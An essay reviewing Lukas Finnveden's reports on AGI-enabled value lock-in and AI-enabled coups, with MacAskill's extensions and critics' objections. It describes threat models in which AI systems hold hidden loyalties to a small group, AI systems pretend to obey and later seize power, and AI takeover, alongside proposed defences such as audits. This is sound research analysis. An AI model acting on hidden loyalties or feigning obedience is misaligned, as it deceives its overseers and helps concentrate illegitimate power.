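# The influence and reception of Lukas Finnveden's work on lock-in and power concentration

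## The two reports and what they claim

Lukas Finnveden is a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who writes about how advanced AI could change who holds power and for how long. Two of his co-written reports address this question. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to hold a society's values fixed for millions of years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state.

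Forethought, a research organisation, hosts both reports and lists Finnveden as an affiliate. He studied computer science at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, was a research scholar at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, according to Forethought's author page, *Lukas Finnveden*.

Finnveden wrote both reports with others. The lock-in report began with Jess Riedel, who worked on the topic while at Open Philanthropy, partly with input from the researcher Carl Shulman, and produced about fifty pages of notes. Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) appeared on his own website. The philosopher William MacAskill was then writing *What We Owe the Future*, a book about our obligations to distant generations, and wanted Riedel to finish the work so that he could cite it, but Riedel had no time. Riedel and Shulman agreed to be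 co-authors if someone else would write a public version, which is how Finnveden became involved, as he told Future Matters, a newsletter on existential risk. Finnveden was the lead author and did most of the work, but Shulman contributed many of the ideas.

The lock-in report dates from October 2022. One version of its page shows 12 October 2023, which is probably why Tom Davidson and colleagues cite it as 2023. Davidson is the first author of the coup report, and Rose Hadshar is the third. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while at Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgements do not show which of them contributed which ideas, so it is safest to treat the ideas as joint.

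### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so that early events would determine what comes long afterwards. They contrast this with the views that humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years, that Darwinian competition will push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, and that moral reflection will lead it to some particular higher goal. Another rival view is that the future will stay unpredictable forever, so that at no point could anyone foresee the next thousand years.

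Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in as an event after which the long-run outcome of some important feature of the world is much less open than before. In value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Only a subset of the original possibilities remains, and no powerful actor is at all likely to adopt values from outside it. A permanent lock-in would last as long as the civilisation does, but they also count a lock-in that ends earlier if it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. Finnveden told Future Matters that the likelihoods are those a highly informed, reasonable observer would assign, because people can be wrong about whether lock-in has happened.

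Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had used a simpler definition, in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues rejected it because it requires distinguishing what a civilisation cannot change from what it does not want to change, a distinction that becomes unclear once people can build AI systems that prefer things to stay as they are. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a rash decision to impose one person's current opinions on everybody and a thoughtful society that has heard every argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in, as they use the term, is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

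The argument is conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans, in both quality and cost, at every task that matters for the argument. It does not require superintelligence. The report makes three assertions about a world with AGI.

### Storing the values

The first claim is that people will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values without losing any information. Written records are not detailed enough for this. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma raised by a new technology, because they recorded too few of their views. If whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) becomes possible, an institution could instead store the mind itself and ask it questions. Without emulation, an AGI could spend years asking a group of people about edge cases until it could predict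 their judgements, and the institution could store the AGI.

Stored minds are data, which hardware failures can corrupt. The standard remedy is to keep several copies and take the majority reading. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially with their number. Computation can be protected the same way, by having several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. If $k$ machines perform each step, the chance of a wrong majority is roughly $e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$, so a computation of $w$ steps produces about $w e^{-ck}$ errors. Keeping that number constant only requires $k$ to grow in proportion to $\log w$, so the total work grows as $w \log w$. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the number of machines needed per step.

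This depends on the data being digital and on errors occurring independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, so the copies also have to be stored far apart. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

### Acting on them faithfully

Even if values are stored perfectly, something still has to act on them. Finnveden and colleagues next claim that, with enough investment, institutions built from AGI systems could pursue such values competently and faithfully until something external stops them or the values themselves call for stopping.

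That presupposes some solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals that their makers intend. The authors think that an institution seeking lock-in faces an easier version of this problem than usual. Human-level systems would be enough, and they would not have to outperform unaligned rivals, because a dominant institution could ban the rivals. It could then use very slow and expensive methods to inspect its own AIs. The AI's values would not have to match the institution's exactly, since a group might prefer handing over once to an AI that mostly shares its values to trusting an endless chain of human successors. The authors therefore suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution, but they do not predict that anyone will make the effort. If nobody does, they expect AI takeover (AI systems seizing control for their own goals)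 rather than a continuation of ordinary human politics.

Value drift, an unintended change over time in what a system pursues, is the harder problem. Error correction does not help with it, since an AI could change its goals by correctly processing something it has learned. Human values seem to be a mix of heuristics and intuitions that shift with experience, and an AGI's values might be similar. So the authors design their institution on the assumption that individual AIs may drift.

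For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. The briefing could bias the answer, so the institution starts several copies, gives them the evidence in different orders and has them discuss it. Majority votes among AIs with slightly different histories cancel out random drift. The institution frequently resets AIs in routine jobs to a tested state. An AI doing research could not make progress if it were reset that often, so it is supervised by copies that have spent much less time on the subject and must approve each new design.

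Some inputs might still unsettle the system, such as an argument that sets better-informed copies against less-informed ones. An institution that feared this enough could design weak AIs to recognise and screen out such arguments, halt philosophy altogether, or halt technological progress as well. Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend any of this. They include the methods because they also want to know what an unscrupulous actor could do. They point out that the same tools suppress moral reflection along with corruption, and that endlessly resetting and testing minds might be a moral catastrophe if those minds can suffer. They also concede that institutions that take philosophy seriously might all converge on similar behaviour, in which case only institutions that refused to think certain things through could lock in a wide variety of values.

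### Keeping power

The last assertion is that such an institution could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years or more, provided that most of the world's major powers jointly created it and equipped it to defend itself. The authors use the term "dominant institution" for one that has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time.

Finnveden and colleagues think that the usual causes of collapse would no longer pose much of a threat, though history seems to be against them (Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years). A world government has no foreign enemies, and AI systems do not die of old age. It is unclear how much the ageing of rulers has mattered. They cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator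 would last only four more years without ageing. The institution could keep copies of everything it needs all over the Earth, so only a global disaster could destroy it. Ord put the existential risk to humans from natural disasters at around 1 in 10,000 this century. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly because their dust blocks the sun for years, which would matter little to machines running on nuclear power or stored fuel.

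The remaining threat is human opponents. Many states have fallen because soldiers or security forces turned on the regime or stood aside. A regime whose essential workers are all loyal AIs cannot fall that way, and it can survive a strike by everyone else. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Eight A100 chips together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Renting them cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the authors expected the price of computation to fall substantially. They doubt that an institution would need so much surveillance, because it would probably be enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

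Finnveden told Future Matters that this assertion basically follows from the other two. It follows only if an institution is assumed to be dominant already, and the authors spend little time on how it would become so. They say only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise, but they give some reasons why it could happen anyway. Stability could build up gradually, with no single moment of decision. And if AGI speeds up wars and shifts of power, rulers who only want to keep their position for a natural lifetime may have to make society far more stable than it is now. Making it a few orders of magnitude more stable still might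 then take little extra effort.

They call the parts of the argument on storage and outside disruption solid. They are less certain that the values would be faithfully pursued. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they would give at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

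The two time spans are not equally well supported. A civilisation content to stay on Earth can fall back on stagnation. One that means to outlast the Earth needs space travel, which requires further technological progress and so AIs that keep learning. Learning makes drift possible, so the trillion-year claim depends much more on the step that the authors trust least.

Their main exception is alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution at first contact. The models they cite place that contact billions of years away, so it hardly affects the next few million years. Within the institution's own territory, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because some hacks might cause worldwide damage only if power were centralised.

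### AI-enabled coups

The lock-in report describes how loyal AI workers could protect a regime from its own people. Two and a half years later, Davidson and colleagues asked what such workers could do for someone who had not yet taken power.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove the need for human cooperation. The report considers systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems are far beyond anything available in April 2025. If they were as computationally efficient as a human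 brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- **AI loyal only to institutional leaders.** A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that answer to one person. This can come about without any plot. The head of state is often the formal head of the military and so has a respectable reason to want its AI to obey, and a war may rush the systems into service. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. Nor would the plotters need the whole army: coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.
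- **Secret loyalties.** An AI system appears to serve its official purpose but has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, much as a spy does. The authors think that executives of leading AI companies are the likeliest beneficiaries, ahead of officials and foreign states. The danger is greatest when one developer is so far ahead that nobody outside it has the skill or the access to check its systems before governments and armies adopt them.
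- **Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** This does not require any AI in the army or the civil service. A few people with far better hacking, strategic advice or weapons design than everyone else could use it to gain power by several routes, including conventional ones such as winning elections and then dismantling checks on the executive. Rising costs, AI-driven research and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading developers. Inside each one, automation could replace the researchers who now work with the best models.

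The report therefore recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs (the documents that describe how a model should behave) and into their contracts with governments. They should audit models for secret loyalties and build security that holds even against their own senior executives. They should disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and share capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself.

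Davidson and colleagues want governments to make these measures a condition of procurement, put them into law, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against merging frontier development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary, although a single project might reduce racing between developers and protect models better against theft.

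The authors accept that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could strip out the safeguards beforehand. They reply that a government cannot alter a supplier's terms of service by itself, that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight, and that many would-be usurpers act only if they get an easy chance. The last point is plausible, but it is a guess about people, and the authors say in a footnote that they make no claims about how common such people are. So although they call the risk "alarmingly high", their argument mostly establishes that the means for a coup would exist. The lock-in report likewise mostly establishes that the means for lock-in would exist.

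### From a coup to lock-in

In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues assumed a dominant institution and gave the example of one that most of the world's powers had agreed to create. A coup could create one without that agreement. Davidson and colleagues connect the two reports, citing the earlier one for the claim that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals.

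A coup captures only one state, however, and other states could prevent a lock-in there unless treaties of non-interference were also locked in. Going from control of one state to control of the world depends on a further claim, that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all the others. Davidson (2025), announcing the report in *AI-enabled coups*, suggested that someone who wanted to rule the world might well do best by first staging a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led on superhuman AI.

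A coup could succeed with AI systems that only pretend to obey, though they might later take power from the person they had installed. Locking in that person's values requires aligned systems, which actually share or serve those values. A coup would therefore produce the kind of institution the 2022 report describes only if the country where it happened went on to dominate the world and the AIs kept obeying.

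## MacAskill's use of the lock-in argument

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022) argues for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Chapter 4 discusses why this might happen soon. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a key part of his argument rests on three contentious claims: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to go from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

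The chapter's main historical example is Confucianism, which began as one of many competing schools of thought in ancient China and later served as the philosophy of government for centuries. MacAskill had also drafted a discussion of persistence studies, a field that looks for the effects of events such as the slave trade on societies much later. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, he left it out because critics had questioned the field's methods and, after commissioning a review of some key papers, he no longer trusted the findings enough to include them. The historical evidence shows that values can last a long time, but the claim that they could last indefinitely depends on AGI.

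MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. He argues that AGI could cause this because software can be copied exactly and does not age. People could preserve their values by building AGI agents with goals close to their own and leaving those agents to act for them, by specifying the future they want in detail and hard-coding it as an AGI's goal, or by uploading their own minds. Those values would still have rivals, but MacAskill adds that a single value system might become dominant worldwide, most likely by conquest. He also considers an AGI that takes over and imposes its own goals. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length in a critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias.

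Note 35 to the chapter refers readers to "Finnveden, Riedel, and Shulman (2022)" for more detail on how AI might do this. Readers could not look up the report in August, because Finnveden and colleagues did not post it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, until 29 October. The note appears in the full set of notes on the book's website. The printed book includes a selection of them.

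The report's absence mattered to the argument because exact copying explains how a set of values could survive, but not why AI systems that keep learning would go on pursuing those values. Hanson attacked the book on this point, among others. The 2022 report covers this problem, known as value drift, at length.

### The early response

Longtermists had lacked a careful treatment of lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had written a series of essays arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in history, and he named lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. He considered it a real possibility but had no in-depth technical report to cite, only Riedel's informal notes. He also thought the series would still point to a badly underrated issue even if lock-in were impossible.

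The 2022 report supplied what Karnofsky had lacked. It scored 154 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also curated it. Van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the Future Matters newsletter, called it one of the most important recent contributions to "longtermist macrostrategy", roughly the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the distant future. The research organisation Formation Research later took up lock-in risk as its subject. The book's version of the argument spread separately, for instance through a video on value lock-in by A Happier World. Nearly all of this response came from people who already cared about the very long term, so it is weak evidence of how others would receive the argument.

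### Three definitions of lock-in

Ord's definition is about whether people could change something. MacAskill's 2022 definition is about whether values last. The report's definition is about how far the range of likely outcomes has narrowed. Most, but not all, of the scenarios that worry these authors meet all three definitions.

The society described earlier, which has heard every argument and will probably not change its mind, is not locked in by Ord's definition, because nothing stops it from changing. It is locked in by MacAskill's definition, because its values will persist. This is consistent with the book's recommendation to spend centuries on reflection if necessary *before* locking values in, which implies that a sufficiently careful lock-in could be acceptable. The report acknowledges that its own definition covers this society too.

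It is unclear whether Ord's definition covers a ruler who could change course tomorrow but never will, because change is easy for the ruler and almost impossible for everyone else. Under the other two definitions, this case is lock-in if the ruler's values last and a well-informed observer could tell that they would.

MacAskill later gave an example that distinguishes his own 2022 definition of lock-in from the report's. In it, either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after someone builds aligned superintelligence. In either case, the system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, so no particular arrangement persists, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is. A definition based on narrowing possibilities covers this example, while one based on persistence does not.

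The report's definition handles the cases best, but it is too broad to help much in deciding what to want. Finnveden told Future Matters that it was "very much not up to the task of separating good futures from bad ones". He would regard it as a huge tragedy if a few people imposed their values on the world without much thought. But it might be very good to have stable institutions that made it hard for a small group to seize power, or that protected some human rights. He thought that future work needed finer categories of stability and of governance. He and his co-authors had studied extreme lock-in because it is unusually easy to analyse, and he doubted that most important decisions concern that extreme.

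### Persistent path-dependence

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill answers a common objection to longtermism, which is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually wash out, with extinction as the one exception. On this view, longtermists should work on preventing extinction and not on making the future better in other ways.

MacAskill first argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he gives better than even odds that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, there is about a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth roughly 75% less than it first appeared.

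AI takeover is a harder case for the objector. The AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so calling takeover bad for the long term means judging one civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no good reason to accept that judgement but refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Someone could reply that the gap between human and AI values is much wider and so easier to judge, but MacAskill answers that futures under human direction also vary enormously in value.

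To meet the objection, MacAskill needs effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He describes the 2022 report as the best discussion of lock-in he knows of and its definition as the best available, but he prefers his own term because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas some of the central cases involve powerful people who could leave but will not. The report's definition also has no sharp boundary, because it does not specify how much uncertainty has to disappear. MacAskill concludes that lock-in in the report's sense is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. In the footnotes to the collected series, *Better Futures* (2025), he adds that the word "lock-in" had confused readers of his drafts and could make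 people underestimate how much good they might do by changing the future's course.

He then retells the report's main argument through an example. A country, a company or an alliance has become the world's dominant power after AGI and wants to keep some constitution in force forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
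2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country directly. Or every military and police AI could obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building AIs that do not, and defer to the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether the working AIs, which change as they learn, still have their original goals.

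MacAskill compares the fourth step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. The argument depends mostly on this step, but he does not describe the safeguards against biased briefings that Finnveden and colleagues proposed for it.

MacAskill relaxes one of the report's assumptions. A single country could use the same method at home, and the result could last indefinitely if that country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by a treaty that their AIs enforce, provided each could inspect the other's military and police AIs well enough to confirm they were loyal to the treaty.

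### Further mechanisms

Several of the mechanisms MacAskill adds do not involve an AGI-run institution. The simplest is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but smaller effect, because the people who held power during the transition to AGI could still hold it in the distant future.

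MacAskill also expects that people will be able to design their successors, and that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approves of the regime, and wouldn't need the close surveillance that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If moral progress happens mostly because new generations replace old ones, as people often say of science, then parents and AI developers could unintentionally stop it by passing on their exact views.

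Strong self-modification would let people fix their own beliefs in the same way. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever, whatever the evidence. Ordinary people might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they could never adopt a view their community finds abhorrent. Some preferences would also be self-sustaining, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. This matters for the long term mainly if the people who do it stay in power for a very long time.

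Defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it, could preserve a division of power without any single dominant institution. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that whole star systems will be defence-dominant, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move resources across many light-years in view of the defender, and would know only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could surround itself with dust, which is extremely destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light. Whoever first obtained a star system could then keep it. Settlement might also begin early, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to the galaxies beyond. He does not call this lock-in, because ideas could still spread between systems whose borders never moved.

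A civilisation that had discovered every important technology would no longer be disrupted by new ones, and a single world power would have no competitors to disrupt it. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would probably be especially bad, because the people most likely to become global dictator are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

His overall estimate is that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Write $V$ for the value of the future and $I$ for everything that happens by 2100. Then

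$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{Var}(E[V \mid I]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid I)].$$

The first term on the right is the part of the uncertainty that this century's events resolve. MacAskill puts it at about a third of the total, which would leave two-thirds still open in 2100. The typical standard deviation of outcomes would have shrunk by only about 18%, a much milder claim than the image of glass setting suggests. He gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as his considered opinion.

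### Lock-in escape velocity

Some of these technologies may be decades away, but MacAskill thinks the decisive moment could come before they exist. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Together these periods cover 70 years, but the leaders never needed to be able to plan for more than 40 at once. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with the idea that people will live indefinitely once medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy each year.

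The doubling is not enough by itself. Say that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. Seventeen periods take them past a million years, but their chance of lasting that long is $0.9^{17}$, or about 17%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If instead the risk halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), their chance of lasting forever is about 81%. MacAskill gives the general condition in a footnote. If $h(t)$ is the risk of losing power per unit of time, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is

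$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds},$$

and this stays above zero forever only if the integral stays finite, for which $h(t)$ has to fall faster than $1/t$. A constant risk per doubling is exactly the case in which it falls only as fast as $1/t$. So the leaders have to become more secure with each period, and not just plan for longer ones. For practical purposes the difference may not matter much, since even a 17% chance of a million-year regime would be alarming.

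MacAskill uses the 2022 report's point that stability could build up gradually as a reason to expect lock-in. He also extends the point from how long lock-in lasts to how much it fixes, since a group might secure only its own position at first and start fixing particular laws later. He thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. His example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of the founders' liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and AGI-enforced institutions then adopt those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future even though they had no technology for doing so.

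### From feasible to fairly likely

The 2022 report is mainly about what AGI would make feasible. MacAskill says that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to cause persistent path-dependence, and his claim requires several further premises.

MacAskill's argument depends on four conditions. The first is that AGI arrives in time, for which he cites a 2025 forecast on Metaculus that gave a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. The second is that AGI sets off explosive technological and industrial growth, which he considers more likely than not. The third is that this growth concentrates power. He expects this because even a small lead can soon become decisive when capabilities grow faster than exponentially. The fourth is that the winners want to entrench themselves. MacAskill argues that they will have strong reasons to do so at least temporarily, since new weapons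 and ideologies would threaten them, and that longer lives would give even purely selfish rulers a motive to stay entrenched.

His evidence about motives is historical. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These cases are good evidence that rulers try to entrench their beliefs. The English case also shows how quickly a successor can undo the attempt, so the claim that future attempts will succeed still depends on the technology.

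All of these premises together are less likely to be true than any one of them, but some of MacAskill's routes to lock-in don't need them all. Neither a treaty enforced by AIs nor the division of star systems that are easier to defend than to attack requires a dominant power, and he thinks path-dependence happens by default in the second case. A reader who doubts that one country will pull far ahead of the rest could therefore still accept much of his conclusion. There is less reason to accept it, at least for this century, if AGI seems unlikely to cause explosive growth, because he relies on that growth to bring most of the other technologies within a lifetime.

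### Keeping options open

In 2022, MacAskill advised keeping options open for as long as possible. He recommended political experiments and cultural diversity, and as an ideal he proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people could work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He noted that people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as those that protect free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in, and he called this the lock-in paradox.

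MacAskill's 2025 series makes more specific proposals, although he warns that he has not vetted them deeply and that some may do harm. He wants to prevent autocracy after AGI, drawing on Davidson and colleagues' work on coups, and to delay large claims on resources in space. He would also slow the period of fastest AI progress, but acknowledges that putting one country or project in the lead to do this could itself create an overwhelmingly powerful actor.

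Another proposal is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. One drawback he mentions is that rivals might spend enormous resources to gain influence just before each renewal.

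These measures are meant to lead towards what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of the world in which society can guide itself to a nearly best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests it would have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures open, and careful collective decisions. The long reflection is one form it could take. Viatopia is also the kind of category Finnveden said was missing, because it distinguishes stability that protects people's ability to correct mistakes from stability that removes it.

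In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that a society that would never agree to centuries of reflection might still get there in small steps. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, find that a second month would help, and continue in that way. Or it might convene delegates from every country to write a constitution for the world after AGI, perhaps starting with one that lasts only a year. This would be a better use of escape velocity, since each short delay would make a longer one easier to obtain.

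Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, doubted that the two processes are alike. Rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, and power helps them get more power. People who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue, so nothing guarantees that one pause will lead to a longer one. MacAskill's argument depends on a first period of reflection making people want more of it, which is possible, but he does not show that it would. Watts also observed that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

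## Objections to the lock-in argument

Most published criticism of the lock-in argument is about MacAskill's book, which had far more readers than the 2022 report. Critics of the report mostly wrote in comments on its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Finnveden and Riedel answered some of them. The book and the report rely on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

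### Storage

The economist Philip Trammell questioned the report's claim that digital error correction could preserve values for billions of years. In a comment on the summary by Finnveden and colleagues, he accepted that extra copies make errors rarer, but pointed out that with any fixed number of copies, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. He asked how much extra storage would be needed to keep the chance of an error in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data below 1% over a billion years.

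Finnveden replied with a calculation that assumes people keep servicing the hardware and move the data to a new drive when an old one is about to fail. He excluded data left unattended on a drive, because error correction cannot help once the whole drive has lost its magnetism. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about $q = 1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ errors per bit per day. The computer keeps $N$ copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, so an error becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With $m = (N+1)/2$, the daily chance of that is about $\binom{N}{m} q^m$. A billion years has about $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ days.

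| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a billion years | Effect on the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost no bit survives untouched |
| 3 | About 2 in 10 billion | A million or so errors |
| 5 | About 1 in $10^{20}$ | 99.99% chance of no error at all |

An earthquake or a careless deletion could destroy all five copies if they were kept in one building. Finnveden therefore assumed that the whole store is kept at five sites, that each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and that someone replaces a lost copy within a day. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one site is always working is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

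Trammell noted that a billion years might be only a small part of the future. On the same assumptions, though, a longer period requires little more storage. Seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 times the original storage, would keep the chance of loss below 0.1% for a trillion years.

The assumption of independent failures matters much more than the number of copies. Suppose an event that destroys all five sites on the same day happens once in a billion years on average. The chance of the data surviving a billion years would then fall from 99.96% to about 37%. Adding sites would help only if the event couldn't reach them. So the storage claim depends partly on the institution's power to prevent worldwide disasters and attacks.

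Trammell then suggested that a civilisation that devoted 24/25 of its storage to redundancy might lose out to a less careful rival, and that even one without rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times the capacity. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but said that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources. He also suggested that random errors might be more like cancer than a gradual change of values, because they could split a civilisation into factions that a united enemy would easily conquer. Competing civilisations would therefore want to prevent them too. He thought a ruler without rivals would have resources to spare and would use them for safety unless it cared much less about the distant future than about the present. These replies largely succeed, because an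 institution can restore its working AIs from a few protected originals and so does not need to protect everything they produce.

### Drift

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, raised a problem that extra copies cannot solve. His example, also in the comments on the post by Finnveden and colleagues, is a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It makes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. But the argument exploits a flaw in how the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new design produces something else. The stored values are intact, and every AI believes it is still following them.

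Majority voting between copies of an AI removes only the errors that differ between them. If the copies share a flaw that makes them accept a bad argument for a new design of hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), they would all vote for that design. The civilisation could instead lock in one particular design. Wei Dai replied that this design might be a poor one, and that another bad argument could still mislead the AIs about how to make as much of it as possible.

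Finnveden broadly agreed. He said it is an open question how reliably a civilisation would reason if it kept thinking about its values, though it could repeat the reasoning under different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. His best guess was that competent civilisations that want to be right would probably succeed, because it is hard for many open-minded people with unlimited time to stay wrong forever. He was more pessimistic about civilisations attached to their current views.

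Wei Dai also doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocks misleading arguments. Finnveden suggested having most AIs do narrow jobs, a few work on engineering, and none do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai answered that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so an institution may not be able to stop philosophical progress without also stopping technological progress. In the report, Finnveden and colleagues say that purely technological progress seems unlikely to cause drift, but they do not argue for this. If Wei Dai is right, an institution would have to halt technological progress to be safe from drift, which could rule out the space travel on which the trillion-year claim depends.

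Riedel asked whether Wei Dai was really questioning the desirability of lock-in, since "AGI and Lock-in" mostly claims only that it is feasible. Wei Dai replied that feasibility may not be worth discussing apart from how much value would be lost. If the only way to achieve lock-in loses 99% of the universe's potential value, he argued, that is more important to know than that lock-in is possible. He then conceded that this might be unfair, because he already accepted that lock-in was feasible with an extreme loss of value and other readers might not.

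Finnveden and colleagues discuss the cost of stability mainly in economic terms. They expect a society with AGI to be so rich that it could pay for stability while everyone on Earth lived extremely well. Wealth does not reduce the loss that concerns Wei Dai, which is the value a society loses when it stops correcting its philosophical mistakes. His objection gives a thoughtful society a strong reason not to lock in its values this way. It gives much less reason to expect that nobody will, because a ruler already certain of being right would not see an end to moral reflection as a loss.

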